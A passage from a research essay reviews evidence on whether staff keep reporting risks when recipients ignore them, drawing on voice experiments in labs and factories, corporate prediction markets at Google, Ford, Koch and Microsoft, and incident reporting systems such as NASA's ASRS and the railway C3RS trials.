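| Asked and overrode the agent's choice | 23 | $2.48 | 48% | $7.24 |

Principals who asked received average transfers of $3.48, almost the same as those who did not. Compared with principals who didn't ask, they received more when they followed the agent's choice and less when they overrode it. On these figures, a principal who asks would have to follow the agent's choice about 43 percent of the time to get larger transfers than one who never asks, and about 57 percent of the time to earn more. Few managers could promise to accept that share of objections, and in risk reporting they shouldn't, because many of the objections will be wrong.

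However, the evidence that overriding is worse than not asking is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The difference in transfers between these two groups is only marginally significant (p = 0.09), and the difference in the share of agents who transferred nothing is not significant (p = 0.16). The principals also chose whom to override. They tended to override agents whose choice was far from their own, and usually imposed a rule that made small transfers more expensive. Corgnet and Hernán-González allow for this by comparing what the agents gave up instead of what they transferred. Agents gave up $3.29 when the principal had followed their choice and $2.15 when the principal had overridden it, but this difference is also only marginally significant. The abstract of the 2014 journal version of *Don't Ask Me If You Will Not Listen* reaches the same conclusions as the working paper.

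Most principals who ignored the agent's choice said that their own rule was better. In two sessions the experimenters also asked principals what they expected to earn. Those who had overridden their agent expected $13.20 on average, but thought they would have earned $14.70 by following the agent's choice. This is weak evidence, because only 23 principals answered these questions, but it suggests that some people ask for advice they are not ready to take, even when they expect to earn less by ignoring it. Principals also had no way to explain their decisions to agents, who learned which rule had been imposed but not why.

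Two factory experiments examined the same problem over months instead of minutes. Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham (2022), in *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice*, worked with India's largest exporter of ready-made clothes. In June 2016 its workers got a monthly raise of about $6, but they had expected about $23 on average. The researchers then randomly chose half of a sample of 1,871 workers and invited them to take a confidential survey about their jobs, pay and supervisors. The interviewers said the company wanted to know how satisfied its workers were. More than half of those who answered responded negatively to at least one of six statements about their work.

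Invited workers were about 20 percent less likely to quit over the following months. By the end of November, about 18 percent of the whole sample had left, and the gap between the groups was roughly two percentage points. The effect was concentrated among the workers most disappointed by the raise, who also missed fewer days if they had been invited. Managers did not see even a summary of the answers until the researchers had finished collecting data on quitting and attendance, so the company could not have acted on them before then.

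So giving workers a chance to speak seems to have helped for about five months, even with no response at all. This result calls for some caution because the researchers had not registered their analysis plan in advance, and the average effect on quitting is not statistically significant unless they adjust for worker characteristics such as time at the firm. Adhvaryu and colleagues also consider it possible that workers stayed because they expected improvements, or simply because people like being asked. If workers were waiting for improvements, the company would eventually have to make some or disappoint them a second time, which could undo the benefit. We cannot tell from this experiment which explanation is right, because the researchers did not offer the same workers another survey and see who still answered honestly.

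*Improving Management through Worker Evaluations* (Cai and Wang, 2020) reports a longer experiment at a Chinese car maker, with 76 production teams and about 1,250 workers. In half the teams, workers anonymously rated their manager every month for eight months on qualities such as fairness and openness to suggestions. The company posted the results on each team's noticeboard. For the first six months, the ratings made up 20 percent of the manager's performance score, which affected his bonus, raises and chance of promotion. In the last two months, they had no direct effect on the score.

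Worker turnover was 6.2 percentage points lower in the teams that rated their managers, a fall of more than half. The teams' overall performance score rose by about 2 percent, largely because they lost fewer experienced people. Workers also said their managers encouraged them more and criticised them less. The gains in production lasted after the ratings stopped affecting the manager's score, and after the ratings ended. Workers who joined later and never rated anyone also reported more encouragement from managers who had been rated.

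Cai and Wang doubt that the chance to speak mattered most. They compared teams by how well people remembered the ratings some months later. Teams did better when their manager remembered the ratings, but whether the workers remembered them made no difference. Researchers can't randomly assign memory, and a conscientious manager may both remember the ratings and run a better team. Still, the result fits the other evidence that managers had changed their behavior. The journal version, *Improving Management Through Worker Evaluations* (Cai and Wang, 2023), attributes the results to what managers learned from the feedback.

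### Why the results seem to conflict

These studies disagree less than they appear to, because each one compares different groups and measures a different outcome.

| Study | What differed between groups | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lind, Kanfer and Earley | When students could comment, if at all | How fair the procedure seemed |
| Corgnet and Hernán-González | Whether the principal asked, and whether he followed the answer (his own choice) | Money transferred in one round |
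| Adhvaryu and colleagues | The chance to speak | Quitting and absence over about five months |
| Cai and Wang | The chance to speak, with consequences for the manager | Quitting, team performance and well-being |
| Buntaine and colleagues | Responsiveness | Later reports |

Lind, Kanfer and Earley measured fairness, but the question for risk reporting is whether people will speak up again. A student can think it fair that she was allowed to comment on a goal and still see no point in commenting on the next one. Staff might likewise tell their organisation that a reporting channel is fair for some time after they have stopped using it.

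The number of times people are asked also matters. In the Indian factories, the researchers asked for workers' views once after the raise, and people who have had one chance to speak can still hope that it will lead to something. The Kampala reporters had 15 chances to report in eight weeks and could compare what they had sent with what they saw in the street. It is quite possible that asking raises morale the first time and lowers it the fifth, though none of these experiments followed the same employees long enough to show this.

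The laboratory studies also differ in what disappointed people. In Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment, the students who spoke late knew the goal was already final. In Corgnet and Hernán-González's game, the principal paid to learn what the agent wanted and then chose something else. That looks more like a personal rejection, and 75 percent of agents described their reaction to it as negative. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) argue in *An integrative framework* that how a fair procedure affects people depends on how good the outcome was for them, and that neither can be studied alone. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) reports two laboratory studies in which people's motivation to speak also varied with the characteristics of the authority they would address.

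For repeat reporting, the Kampala experiment deserves the most weight because it is the only one that varied the response and counted what people sent afterwards. I would read the dispute differently if the question were only about morale, since being heard has some value of its own.

### From residents, students and factory workers to expert staff

Kampala residents could report a rubbish heap with a free text message and had little reason to fear anyone's reaction, so the experiment mostly tested whether people stop reporting when it seems futile. Staff who report risks usually face more work and more fear. Because of the fear, responding to their reports would do less to keep them reporting than it did in Kampala. The extra work could also lead experts to give up sooner when they hear nothing back.

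The Kampala reporters were also prompted by questions about twice a week. Even so, the 2,866 reporters sent only 5,593 valid reports, or about two each out of a possible 15. Staff mostly have to report risks without a prompt, so the size of the Kampala effect is a poor guide to what an employer would see. The direction of the effect seems much more likely to be the same.

Expert staff differ from the Kampala reporters most in what they can see for themselves. A resident can see that a rubbish heap is gone, but a researcher who objected to a safety test may have only the recipient's explanation as evidence that the recipient did anything. This suggests that explanations matter more to experts, but none of these experiments tests that.

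An expert may also interpret being overruled differently. The students in Corgnet and Hernán-González's game were dividing money, so a principal who imposed his own rule was usually trying to get more of it. An engineer and her manager may both want a safe product but disagree about the evidence. If he gives her a technical reason, she can accept that he acted in good faith, whereas the students had no way to tell whether their principal had. She may also know enough to recognise a bad reason, and a form letter that satisfies a member of the public could annoy her more than silence.

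The factory results on quitting probably matter to employers of experts, because experts can often find another job easily. An expert who gives up on reporting may leave, and the organisation then loses her future reports and her knowledge of problems she had already noticed. But a company could keep its staff with regular surveys and friendly managers and still hear very little about risk.

A workplace trial that varied the response to reports would be more useful than any of these comparisons. The Indian research team has moved toward this with two trials, described in Ideas for India's *Expectations, wage hikes, and worker voice*. The first tests a text-message tool that lets workers raise concerns anonymously and the personnel department reply. The second adds incentives for personnel staff to resolve complaints on time. The article gives no results for either trial.

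A single company would find it hard to run such a trial on its own experts. Suppose it has two groups of 40 researchers who each normally file two reports a year. If responding to one group raised its reports by 20 percent, that group would file 96 in a year and the other 80. That gap of 16 could easily arise by chance, since random variation would often produce a gap of 13 or more. The company would need several years, many more people or a much larger effect to be confident that responding had caused the increase.

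## Corporate prediction markets

An internal prediction market rewards staff for being right, usually with play money and small prizes. This makes it a test of the futility explanation, because staff who gain from trading itself could in principle keep trading honestly for years while managers ignored the prices.

### How trades become a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a product launches on time, and it is trading at 60 cents, which implies a 60 percent chance that it will. An engineer who thinks the chance is 30 percent will want to sell.

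Inside a company she may find nobody to sell to, because there are few traders. Many corporate markets therefore use a program that always offers to trade, at prices set by a formula from the economist Robin Hanson. A trader who moves the probability of an outcome from q to r gains

b × ln(r/q)

points if that outcome happens, where b controls how much trading it takes to move the price. Suppose b is 100 and the engineer moves the chance of a punctual launch from 0.6 to 0.3, which moves the chance of a late one from 0.4 to 0.7. She wins 56 points if the launch is late and loses 69 if it is on time. By her own estimate, that is worth 18 points on average. If she stopped at 0.5 to avoid annoying anyone, she would expect only 10 points, and if she exaggerated and went to 0.1, only 3. Exaggeration costs her something here, unlike on a severity scale where everyone can tick "urgent".

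Economists expected prediction markets to get bad news past middle managers. Koleman Strumpf's introduction to The Journal of Prediction Markets' *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (2009) explains that companies have middle managers partly to spare executives from too much information, but those managers can also hold back whatever makes them look bad. In *Inkling* (2009), Adam Siegel, co-founder of the prediction market vendor Inkling, describes an IT manager at an energy company who was installing a new version of Windows for 10,000 people. The project was late and over budget, and the lieutenants of the three vice-presidents responsible for it were hiding the scale of the problem from their bosses. Going over the lieutenants' heads would have ruined the manager's standing at the company. Siegel concluded that he needed a prediction market.

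In the decision rule, anonymous trading lowers f, and a trade that takes a few clicks lowers c. A market also avoids the "yes men" problem, because the outcome settles the bet regardless of the boss's opinion.

This works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose the engineer puts the yearly chance of a serious failure at 8 percent and the price is 2 percent. If she moves the price to 8 percent and her estimate is right, she loses about 6 points in 92 years out of 100 and wins 139 points in the other eight. She gains on average, but she would probably have left the company or lost interest long before a failure happened. Until then, colleagues who ignored the danger would be ahead of her on the leaderboard.

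### Accuracy at Google, Ford and Koch

The best evidence comes from Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013). *Corporate Prediction Markets* studied Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a privately owned maker of basic materials that the 2015 journal version calls "Firm X". It compared market forecasts with experts' forecasts by mean squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
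|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff with relevant expertise | 58 hand-picked employees |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Average trades per person | 48 | 10 | 220 |
| Market's error compared with experts' | 27% lower | 25% lower | 8 to 9% lower |
| p-value | 0.00004 | 0.104 | 0.002 |

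Ford was the hardest test, because its professional forecasters produce weekly sales figures that guide purchasing and production. It was also the smallest, with 78 forecasts, so the 25 percent improvement there was not statistically significant. At Google and Koch, the "expert" was whoever had set the ranges or thresholds for the question, such as the product manager for Gmail, and may have put less effort into forecasting than Ford's forecasters did. The markets were probably at least as good as the alternatives, but the lowest p-value comes from a comparison with weaker forecasters.

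The total number of trades per person is a poor guide to enthusiasm because the markets ran for different lengths of time. Koch's traders averaged 220 trades each over nearly five years, or about four a month. Google's averaged 48 over two and a half years, or fewer than two a month. Ford's averaged ten over eight months at most, so they may have been about as active as Google's.

Participation in Koch's market was remarkably high, with 57 of the 58 people invited taking part and hardly any dropping out. Koch paid no prizes but publicised the best traders. The market's creator, a senior manager in strategic planning, also wanted it to teach colleagues to think in probabilities and face their mistakes, which didn't depend on anyone acting on a particular price. However, nearly all the questions were about outside events, such as elections and commodity prices, including the price of spandex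 in China. Pessimistic forecasts about such events don't embarrass anyone at headquarters, so Koch's market is weak evidence of whether staff would keep giving bad news about their own projects.

### Optimism, and who corrected it

Google's markets did cover its own projects, but traders were too optimistic about them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that contracts on good outcomes were overpriced by about 10 cents on the dollar, other things being equal, and contracts on projects finishing on time by about 24 cents. They found no significant optimism about demand or product quality, and slight pessimism about outside news. The prices were therefore least reliable where staff had the most control over the outcome, which is also where a manager would most want a frank warning.

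Project members and their friends made about a tenth of the trades, tended to bet on success, and earned lower returns than other traders. Cowgill and Zitzewitz can't tell whether these insiders believed in their projects or wanted to impress management. Experienced programmers at headquarters were less optimistic and more profitable, and their trades made prices more accurate. Bad news about a project therefore seems to have come mostly from knowledgeable colleagues outside the team, whereas a hotline or incident form depends much more on the team itself to report problems.

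Some of the optimism came from mood. After Google's share price rose 2 percent, contracts for good outcomes traded 3 to 4 points higher, but the effect disappeared within a couple of days. New employees were more optimistic than their colleagues. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) also found that people who sat within a few feet of each other traded alike, so several hundred traders held fewer independent opinions than their number suggests.

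The optimism was almost gone by the end of the sample. People learned with experience, and those who kept losing were less likely to return the next quarter. The strategic reasons for optimism presumably hadn't changed between 2005 and 2007, so the decline suggests that the optimism came more from inexperience than from flattery.

This kind of attrition differs from the decay described so far, and not every departure from a market is a sign of disillusion. A market can lose many users and become more accurate, because those who leave are disproportionately those who were wrong. Cowgill and Zitzewitz show who kept trading, but not whether the total number of traders rose or fell.

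### What managers did with the prices

At a company-wide meeting, a senior Google executive said that the company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive to lead an important new effort, and that traders had predicted this. The executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing" at Google. Management then changed its plans for the new team and decided exactly what kind of candidate it wanted, and Google made the hire that quarter.

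After six failures, the executives hardly needed a market to know that hiring was going badly. The market probably just added embarrassment, because Google displayed the prices on its intranet home page. The executives might also have made the hire without the market. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to test whether the markets had an effect by randomly choosing which company goals got one, but they calculated that Google had too few goals for them to detect any plausible effect.

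Ford also used its market, saying in 2011 that trading had helped persuade it not to offer an in-car vacuum cleaner or a Ford-branded bike carrier. Those decisions were easy to change because the features were still only ideas.

Forecasts about projects already under way were less welcome. *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007) reports that markets on project schedules were extremely accurate, sometimes "uncannily so", and that staff enjoyed having a voice. But some of these markets undermined management, and in one case trading was stopped before the scheduled close. None of the groups that tried markets early on made them part of their business. Berg's slides explain that everyone can see the price, so staff may learn that a project is late before its manager has a plan. Berg adds that nobody is interested in the forecast while a project is on time, and that nobody has time for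 it once the project is late.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or limited a prediction market after its prices pointed to trouble with a project. One of those projects, which they could not name, became a debacle that they believe most readers would recognise. They suggest several motives. Executives may not want anyone to be able to measure a project's quality until it is finished, particularly if they expect to be disappointed. They may already know about the problem and want to keep it from demoralising staff. Or they may worry that a price showing imminent failure would count as inside information, which would force the company to restrict its employees' share trading or tell investors early.

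Fortune's *How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (2010) describes a video game company that used the vendor Crowdcast and found that people closer to the top made worse forecasts. Crowdcast's chief executive said the client wanted to stay anonymous partly because the result "may undermine the credibility of their awesome management". This is one anecdote from a vendor, but it suggests why executives might not want to run a prediction market again.

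### Google's second market

Google tried again in 2020, when a group of employees facing the uncertainty of the pandemic built a market called Gleangen. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) reports that more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions by December 2021. Anyone could propose a question, and moderators rewrote the ones that had no clear answer.

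The Google staff who spoke to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* saw no sign that executives paid much attention to Gleangen, the company's internal prediction market. Its most popular use seemed to be predicting when employees would have to return to the office. These are the impressions of a few people, who might not have known what executives were reading, but Schwarz, who created the market, has given a similar account. A summary of his *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024) reports that Gleangen succeeded in collecting predictions, but that it was hard to turn them into anything decision-makers could act on. In a Hacker News discussion of the article, posted by mfro, Schwarz quoted its main lesson, which is that forecasts of competitors' progress mostly avoid the operational problems and managers' "moral mazes" that affect forecasts of a company's own progress.

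Sources disagree about whether Google used its first market. *Google employees place bets, Zitzewitz analyzes data* (The Dartmouth, 2008) includes the claim that Google used the bets in its planning. Hanson, in *Morale Markets vs Decision Markets* (Overcoming Bias), counts Google's among the "morale markets", which managers allow because they are fashionable, show what different groups are thinking and let people feel heard. The hiring episode is consistent with either account.

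Gleangen is hard to explain if people simply stop contributing when nothing seems to happen. Thousands of people made predictions on it that, as far as their colleagues could tell, did not affect any executive's decision, yet Schwarz still called it Google's current internal market in Asterisk (2026), six years after its launch. He also pointed out that Metaculus, a public forecasting site where he used to work, has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with minimal effect on institutions. Some people evidently like forecasting enough to continue whether or not anyone listens. However, we don't know how many of Gleangen's 10,000 users are still active, or how many ever forecast anything that mattered to the company. A third of the questions in Google's first market were for fun, and Schwarz says he also used entertaining questions to attract users to Gleangen.

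### Who gives up first

Siegel has probably seen more of these markets than anyone. In 2026 he wrote that his two companies, Inkling and then Cultivate Labs, had worked with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks. He said clients had cancelled because too few employees took part or because nobody used forecasts that were accurate, but never because the forecasts were too inaccurate. He linked the two reasons by asking why employees should care when their leaders show no demand for the forecasts.

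Siegel's explanation matches the futility explanation almost exactly, and he has 20 years of records. But he sold the product, so he had an interest in an explanation that didn't blame his software. Clients who are tired of a market may also find it politer to blame low participation than to criticise the forecasts. Siegel did not say how many clients left for each reason, or whether leaders lost interest before employees did. The two reasons also overlap, because a market with very few traders is often inaccurate. In Cowgill and Zitzewitz's study, the worst forecasts came from Ford's market on new features, which ran on Inkling's software, but Koch used the same software and its forecasts were excellent.

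Siegel gave a somewhat different account in a 2009 article. There he blamed failed pilots mainly on frightened senior managers, confusion about what to ask, and too few traders, whereas in his 2026 statement he puts the problem down to culture and politics. He also reported in 2009 that 65 to 75 percent of the people invited typically sign up, but that many of them then make only one or two trades in several months. Where all the questions are long-term, people may place their first trades and never return. Participation could fall in these ways without anyone feeling ignored. Siegel did treat futility as a risk from the start, however. He advised having a senior executive announce that somebody will analyse the results, so that employees know they aren't wasting their time.

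Others blame the departure of the markets' founders. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, report that Google's first market ended after its main advocates left, and that Hewlett-Packard's seems to have ended along with its collaboration with academics at Caltech. These departures surely mattered, but companies replace people who do work that executives depend on, so this explanation leaves open why nobody senior wanted the markets to continue.

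Markets also cost more than they appear to because they take staff time. Siegel estimates that one or two people must each spend 8 to 12 hours a week on a new market for the first three months. In a hypothetical example from Yagudin and colleagues, 20 employees paid $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a market, for a total cost of $1,000 to $40,000. They add that even if the forecasts made decisions 20 percent better, the company might not notice the improvement and might drop the market after its trial.

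Writing the questions is much of the work. Schwarz told Clara Collier, in *Behind the scenes* (2026), that it is one of the major bottlenecks in forecasting. Michael Story, a forecaster who worked on the Good Judgment Project, writes in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that players want narrow questions with indisputable answers, such as whether North Korea will test a missile of a certain range by a certain date. Leaders, he says, want to know how worried they should be about North Korea. An organiser who needs to keep the players happy will end up favouring the players' kind of question. Story also points out that somebody must think of a question before anyone can forecast the answer, which may be a market's most serious weakness for risk reporting.

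This argument explains many dull markets. It is less convincing for Microsoft's schedule markets, which covered something managers cared about a great deal and produced accurate forecasts. Berg saw the same trade-off, since a controversial market might not be run again and an uncontroversial one might fizzle out.

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, blamed secrecy. In an interview that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he said the things Google most wanted to forecast, such as whether an acquisition would go through, were too sensitive because anyone who saw the prediction market's price would become an insider under securities law. Cowgill and Zitzewitz confirm that Google avoided questions closely tied to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Still, Google ran markets on more than 60 percent of its quarterly company goals. Secrecy can explain why some questions were missing, but not why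 executives made so little use of the forecasts they received.

Hanson's own explanation is that accurate forecasts threaten managers. Yagudin and colleagues quote his example of a hiring committee whose members claim to want the best candidate for the company but actually want the best one for their own faction. A market on which candidate would do best makes that harder to hide. In *The Trouble With Track Records* (Overcoming Bias), he notes that managers often accept that markets would be more accurate, but object that they are complicated, disrupt the local culture and leak information.

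Story finds this kind of explanation self-serving because it lets forecasters blame everybody else. He often hears from leaders who are keen to set up a market, and he nearly always advises against it. He has an interest in the matter, since his organisation offers written briefings by forecasters as an alternative. Leaders who have yet to start a market also haven't seen an unwelcome price, whereas the managers at Microsoft and the four unnamed companies had.

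Yagudin and colleagues say they are much surer that companies fail to adopt prediction markets than they are of why. Their caution is sensible, but in most of the documented cases the market ended, or had no effect, because of what managers or organisers did. At Microsoft, managers lost interest in the market even though staff enjoyed trading. The main evidence that staff gradually stop taking part when they are ignored comes from Siegel's clients, and we don't know whether staff there were ignored before their participation fell. Corporate markets are therefore stronger evidence that recipients turn down information than that reporters stop providing it.

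### Intelligence agencies

US intelligence agencies have also run prediction markets, and they are a useful comparison because they have no share price or securities regulator. One market ran on a classified network open only to government staff. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared it with traditional intelligence reports in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, and found that, on average, reading the reports did not make people's forecasts more accurate. A published reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, disputes the comparison. The dispute has limited bearing on adoption, since Microsoft's schedule markets were very accurate and did not last either.

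For *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed national security professionals about why the agencies never made systematic use of crowd forecasts. The main barriers they found were bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of how accurate the platforms can be. Perry World House (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise says that earlier American efforts failed for bureaucratic reasons, and contrasts them with a successful British one.

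Horowitz has long researched forecasting, so Story's complaint about self-serving explanations also applies to this study. But the agencies' experience does weaken Varian's argument, because they could put secret questions to people already cleared to see the answers, and their markets still failed to become a regular part of intelligence reporting.

### Agreeing in advance what a forecast will change

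Siegel proposes that leaders agree in advance how a forecast will change a decision. For example, a project head could promise to add staff or move the launch date if the market price for an on-time launch stays below 50 percent for two weeks. Traders would then know that a low price leads to action, which directly addresses the sense of futility. The project head would also find it harder to dismiss a forecast she disliked. Siegel recommends that funders study this idea and does not claim to have shown that it works.

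A market price is hard to interpret when a manager acts on it. Suppose she adds staff whenever the contract for an on-time launch trades below 50 cents. The launch has a 30 percent chance of being on time if she does nothing and an 80 percent chance if she adds staff. If the price is 30 cents, she adds staff, which makes the contract worth 80 cents, so traders buy. If the price is 80 cents, she does nothing, which makes the contract worth 30 cents, so traders sell. No price is correct, and the price will probably hover around 50 cents, so she will learn little from it. Worse, a trader who gives an honest warning loses points because she listened to him.

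The company could instead ask how likely an on-time launch is if the plan stays the same, and cancel all trades if the plan changes. That makes the price meaningful again, but a trader whose warning led to the change earns nothing for it. Someone who wants more staff for the project could also manipulate the market by selling contracts to trigger the promise, and in a play-money market they would risk only a few points.

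A more modest promise avoids most of these difficulties. The project head could commit to publishing, within a week of the price crossing the line, either what she thinks the traders have got wrong or what she plans to do about the problem. She would still make the decision, traders would have evidence that somebody had read the price, and people would have less reason to manipulate it. The promise would work equally well for forecasts of a late product or of a dangerous capability in an AI system. If she then changes the plan, the company would still need to cancel the trades or pay them out at the price just before her announcement.

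### Data that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different sequences of events, so a company's logs could help to tell them apart.

| Explanation | What should happen before the market ends | What should revive it |
|---|---|---|
| Futility | Leaders stop responding, then trading falls, even among people who were winning | A visible decision based on a forecast |
| Founders leave | New questions stop appearing, then trading falls | A replacement organiser |
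| Poor questions | Trading falls most on the dull questions, whether or not leaders respond | Better questions |
| Secrecy | Lawyers reject questions before anyone can trade on them | A small group of cleared traders |
| Threatened managers | Somebody closes the market soon after an unwelcome price, while trading is still healthy | A sponsor senior to those managers |

To check these sequences, a researcher would need weekly counts of active traders, the dates when leaders saw and answered forecasts, the questions organisers rejected, and an explanation of the market's closure from someone other than the person who closed it. A vendor with 150 past clients could assemble much of this. Several causes will often be present at once, so the order of events at one company would not reveal much about which ones mattered, but a pattern across dozens of companies might.

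A randomised trial would be better still. When a question closes, the organisers could tell a random half of its traders what decision-makers did with the forecast, then count how many in each half trade again the next quarter. Google had too few projects for Cowgill and Zitzewitz to test whether markets improve them, but the size of this trial depends on the number of traders instead. If half of the traders would normally return, about 400 in each group would give the company an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 60 percent. Google's first market and Ford's both had enough traders for this.

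## Incident reporting in aviation, railways and hospitals

Pilots, flight attendants, mechanics and air traffic controllers in the United States send NASA more than 10,000 safety reports in most months, 50 years after the reporting system opened. American hospitals also ask staff to report incidents, but the inspector general's two studies found that hospitals miss about half of the harm to patients, or more. How the systems respond to reports might explain some of the difference, but they also differ in who receives the reports, who sees the names, and what happens to people who report their own mistakes.

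### Reports to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn anyone else's. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA has run it since April 1976. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA wanted an outside organisation to receive the reports because it recognised that people would not trust a system run by the body that punishes them.

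NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report. Two analysts with long experience in aviation screen it within five working days. They combine reports about the same event and may phone the reporter for clarification. NASA later returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it, as proof of filing, and destroys the original report.

Proof of the report is valuable because the FAA promises not to fine a pilot or suspend his licence for breaking a rule if he reported the event to NASA within 10 days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The promise excludes crimes, accidents and cases that show a lack of competence.

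NASA can't fix hazards itself, so when a report describes one, NASA sends an alert to whoever can. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. By April 2026, NASA had issued over 8,150 alerts from more than 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280. It also publishes excerpts from reports and the lessons in them in a monthly bulletin, CALLBACK, which gets over 1.5 million reads a year.

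Readers of CALLBACK can see that somebody reads the reports, but a reporter will seldom find out what happened to her own, because NASA cannot write to her once it has removed her name. People have kept reporting to ASRS for half a century, although very few of them have heard back individually, which suggests that responsiveness is not all that matters.

The FAA's promise probably explains much of this. Suppose a pilot has strayed from his assigned altitude and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the FAA will find a violation. If he would give up 100 hours of his time to avoid a suspension, filing a report is worth five hours to him even if nobody reads it. That is a large value for d, the term in the decision rule for what a reporter gains whatever the recipient does. Pilots sent 69 percent of the 8,846 reports NASA received in February 2026. But flight attendants sent 15 percent, and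 they probably have less to fear from the FAA, so protection is unlikely to be the only motive.

### Reports to an employer

An Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) collects reports inside an airline or other aviation company. A committee of company managers, FAA staff and usually union representatives reviews them. The company can know who filed a report, so it can ask that person questions and act sooner than NASA could, but the reporter has to trust the company. Some of these programmes forward their reports electronically to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), so the ASAP and ASRS totals overlap, and some of the growth in ASRS reports may come from forwarding.

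A change in the number of reports is hard to interpret, as recent figures from the Air Charter Safety Foundation show. The foundation runs ASAPs for smaller operators than the big airlines. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) counted 1,072 reports from 292 members in the first half of 2025, with the monthly number falling from 210 in January to 146 in June. The review listed winter weather, better safety and lower participation as possible causes. The *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* gives 2,079 reports for the whole year, which leaves 1,007 for the second half, or about 168 a month. So reporting recovered somewhat after June, and a seasonal dip explains at least part of the fall.

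The annual overview also describes a drop from the previous year as an encouraging sign that members' safety measures were working, and says the foundation will watch for "Reporting Fatigue" in 2026. A falling count could result from either.

### Four railway sites

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail regulator, adapted NASA's approach for its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which began as a pilot in 2007. A train driver who has broken a speed limit, for example, can report it to a neutral third party, now NASA. NASA removes the names and passes the report to the railway's review team of union members, managers and an FRA inspector. The team looks for causes and recommends fixes to senior managers, who decide whether to make them.

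Some events are too urgent for this process. If a crew damages a misaligned switch by running a train through it, the next train may derail. The crew must then tell a manager at once, giving up anonymity in return for protection from discipline.

*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed the first four sites for about five years each.

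| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports per 100 eligible staff | 1.37, then 0.87 | 0.75, then 0.45 | 0.57, then 0.80 | 3.10 on average |
| Staff willing to report, first and last survey | About 50%, then 83% | About 50%, then 83% | No data | 82%, then 62% |
| Derailments | Down 41% | Down 30% in months of high use (those caused by damaged switches) | Down 20%, not statistically significant | No better than in a comparison area |
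| After the trial | Left a few years later | Stayed | Stayed | Left |

Site 4 was the only site where C3RS had no measurable effect on safety, and staff there became less willing to report. Yet it had by far the highest reporting rate, which held steady for nearly five years, so anyone judging the sites by the number of reports would have thought it the most successful.

Corrective action had stalled at Site 4. The senior managers who were supposed to approve fixes did not respond in time, and a second group took over only late in the trial. The review team made a spreadsheet to track its recommendations but didn't update it until years later. Many of the fixes were posters and briefings, since management seemed unwilling to pay for expensive physical changes. Some union representatives had also promoted C3RS mainly as a way to avoid punishment, and many reporters wrote too little for the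 review team to tell what had gone wrong. This made useful fixes harder to find, and staff had little reason to write better reports when little was being fixed.

So the reports from Site 4 became less useful, but their number did not fall. Protection from discipline gave staff a reason to keep filing, but not to describe events well. The FRA has since begun a trial with one large freight railway that limits how many reports staff can make about events their managers already know about.

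Fear also discouraged reporting at Site 4, so the site is not clear proof that futility drives reporters away. The railway disciplined two reporters whose protection under C3RS was in dispute, and one of them lost six months of work. Among staff who said they would not report, 55 percent called the process too much bother, 29 percent worried about punishment and 23 percent expected no change. "Bother" is hard to separate from futility, because half an hour of paperwork is more annoying when it achieves nothing.

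These percentages also come from few people. If the first and last surveys at Site 4 were about the same size, the published test statistic implies roughly 80 respondents in each. About 30 of them would have been unwilling to report, and only about seven would have given futility as a reason.

Workers at Site 4 also rated their supervisors as fairer by the end and felt more comfortable raising concerns with them, so general fear of speaking up had not increased, even if fear of C3RS had. Some workers may have started telling their supervisors about risks instead of reporting them to C3RS.

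The other three sites help separate the effect of making fixes from the effect of publicizing them, which the Kampala experiment could not do. Ranney and colleagues rated all four sites only "fair" at telling the workforce what C3RS had achieved, and some people outside the review teams couldn't name any fixes. Yet willingness to report rose sharply at Sites 1 and 2, where managers made more fixes and mostly settled disputes in ways that kept staff's trust. This suggests that publicity matters less than fixing problems and keeping promises to staff. Still, staff told the evaluators that without feedback they weren't sure their reports mattered. Four sites are also too few to settle the question, particularly since the evaluators knew how each site had turned out when they rated it.

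### Confidentiality and delay

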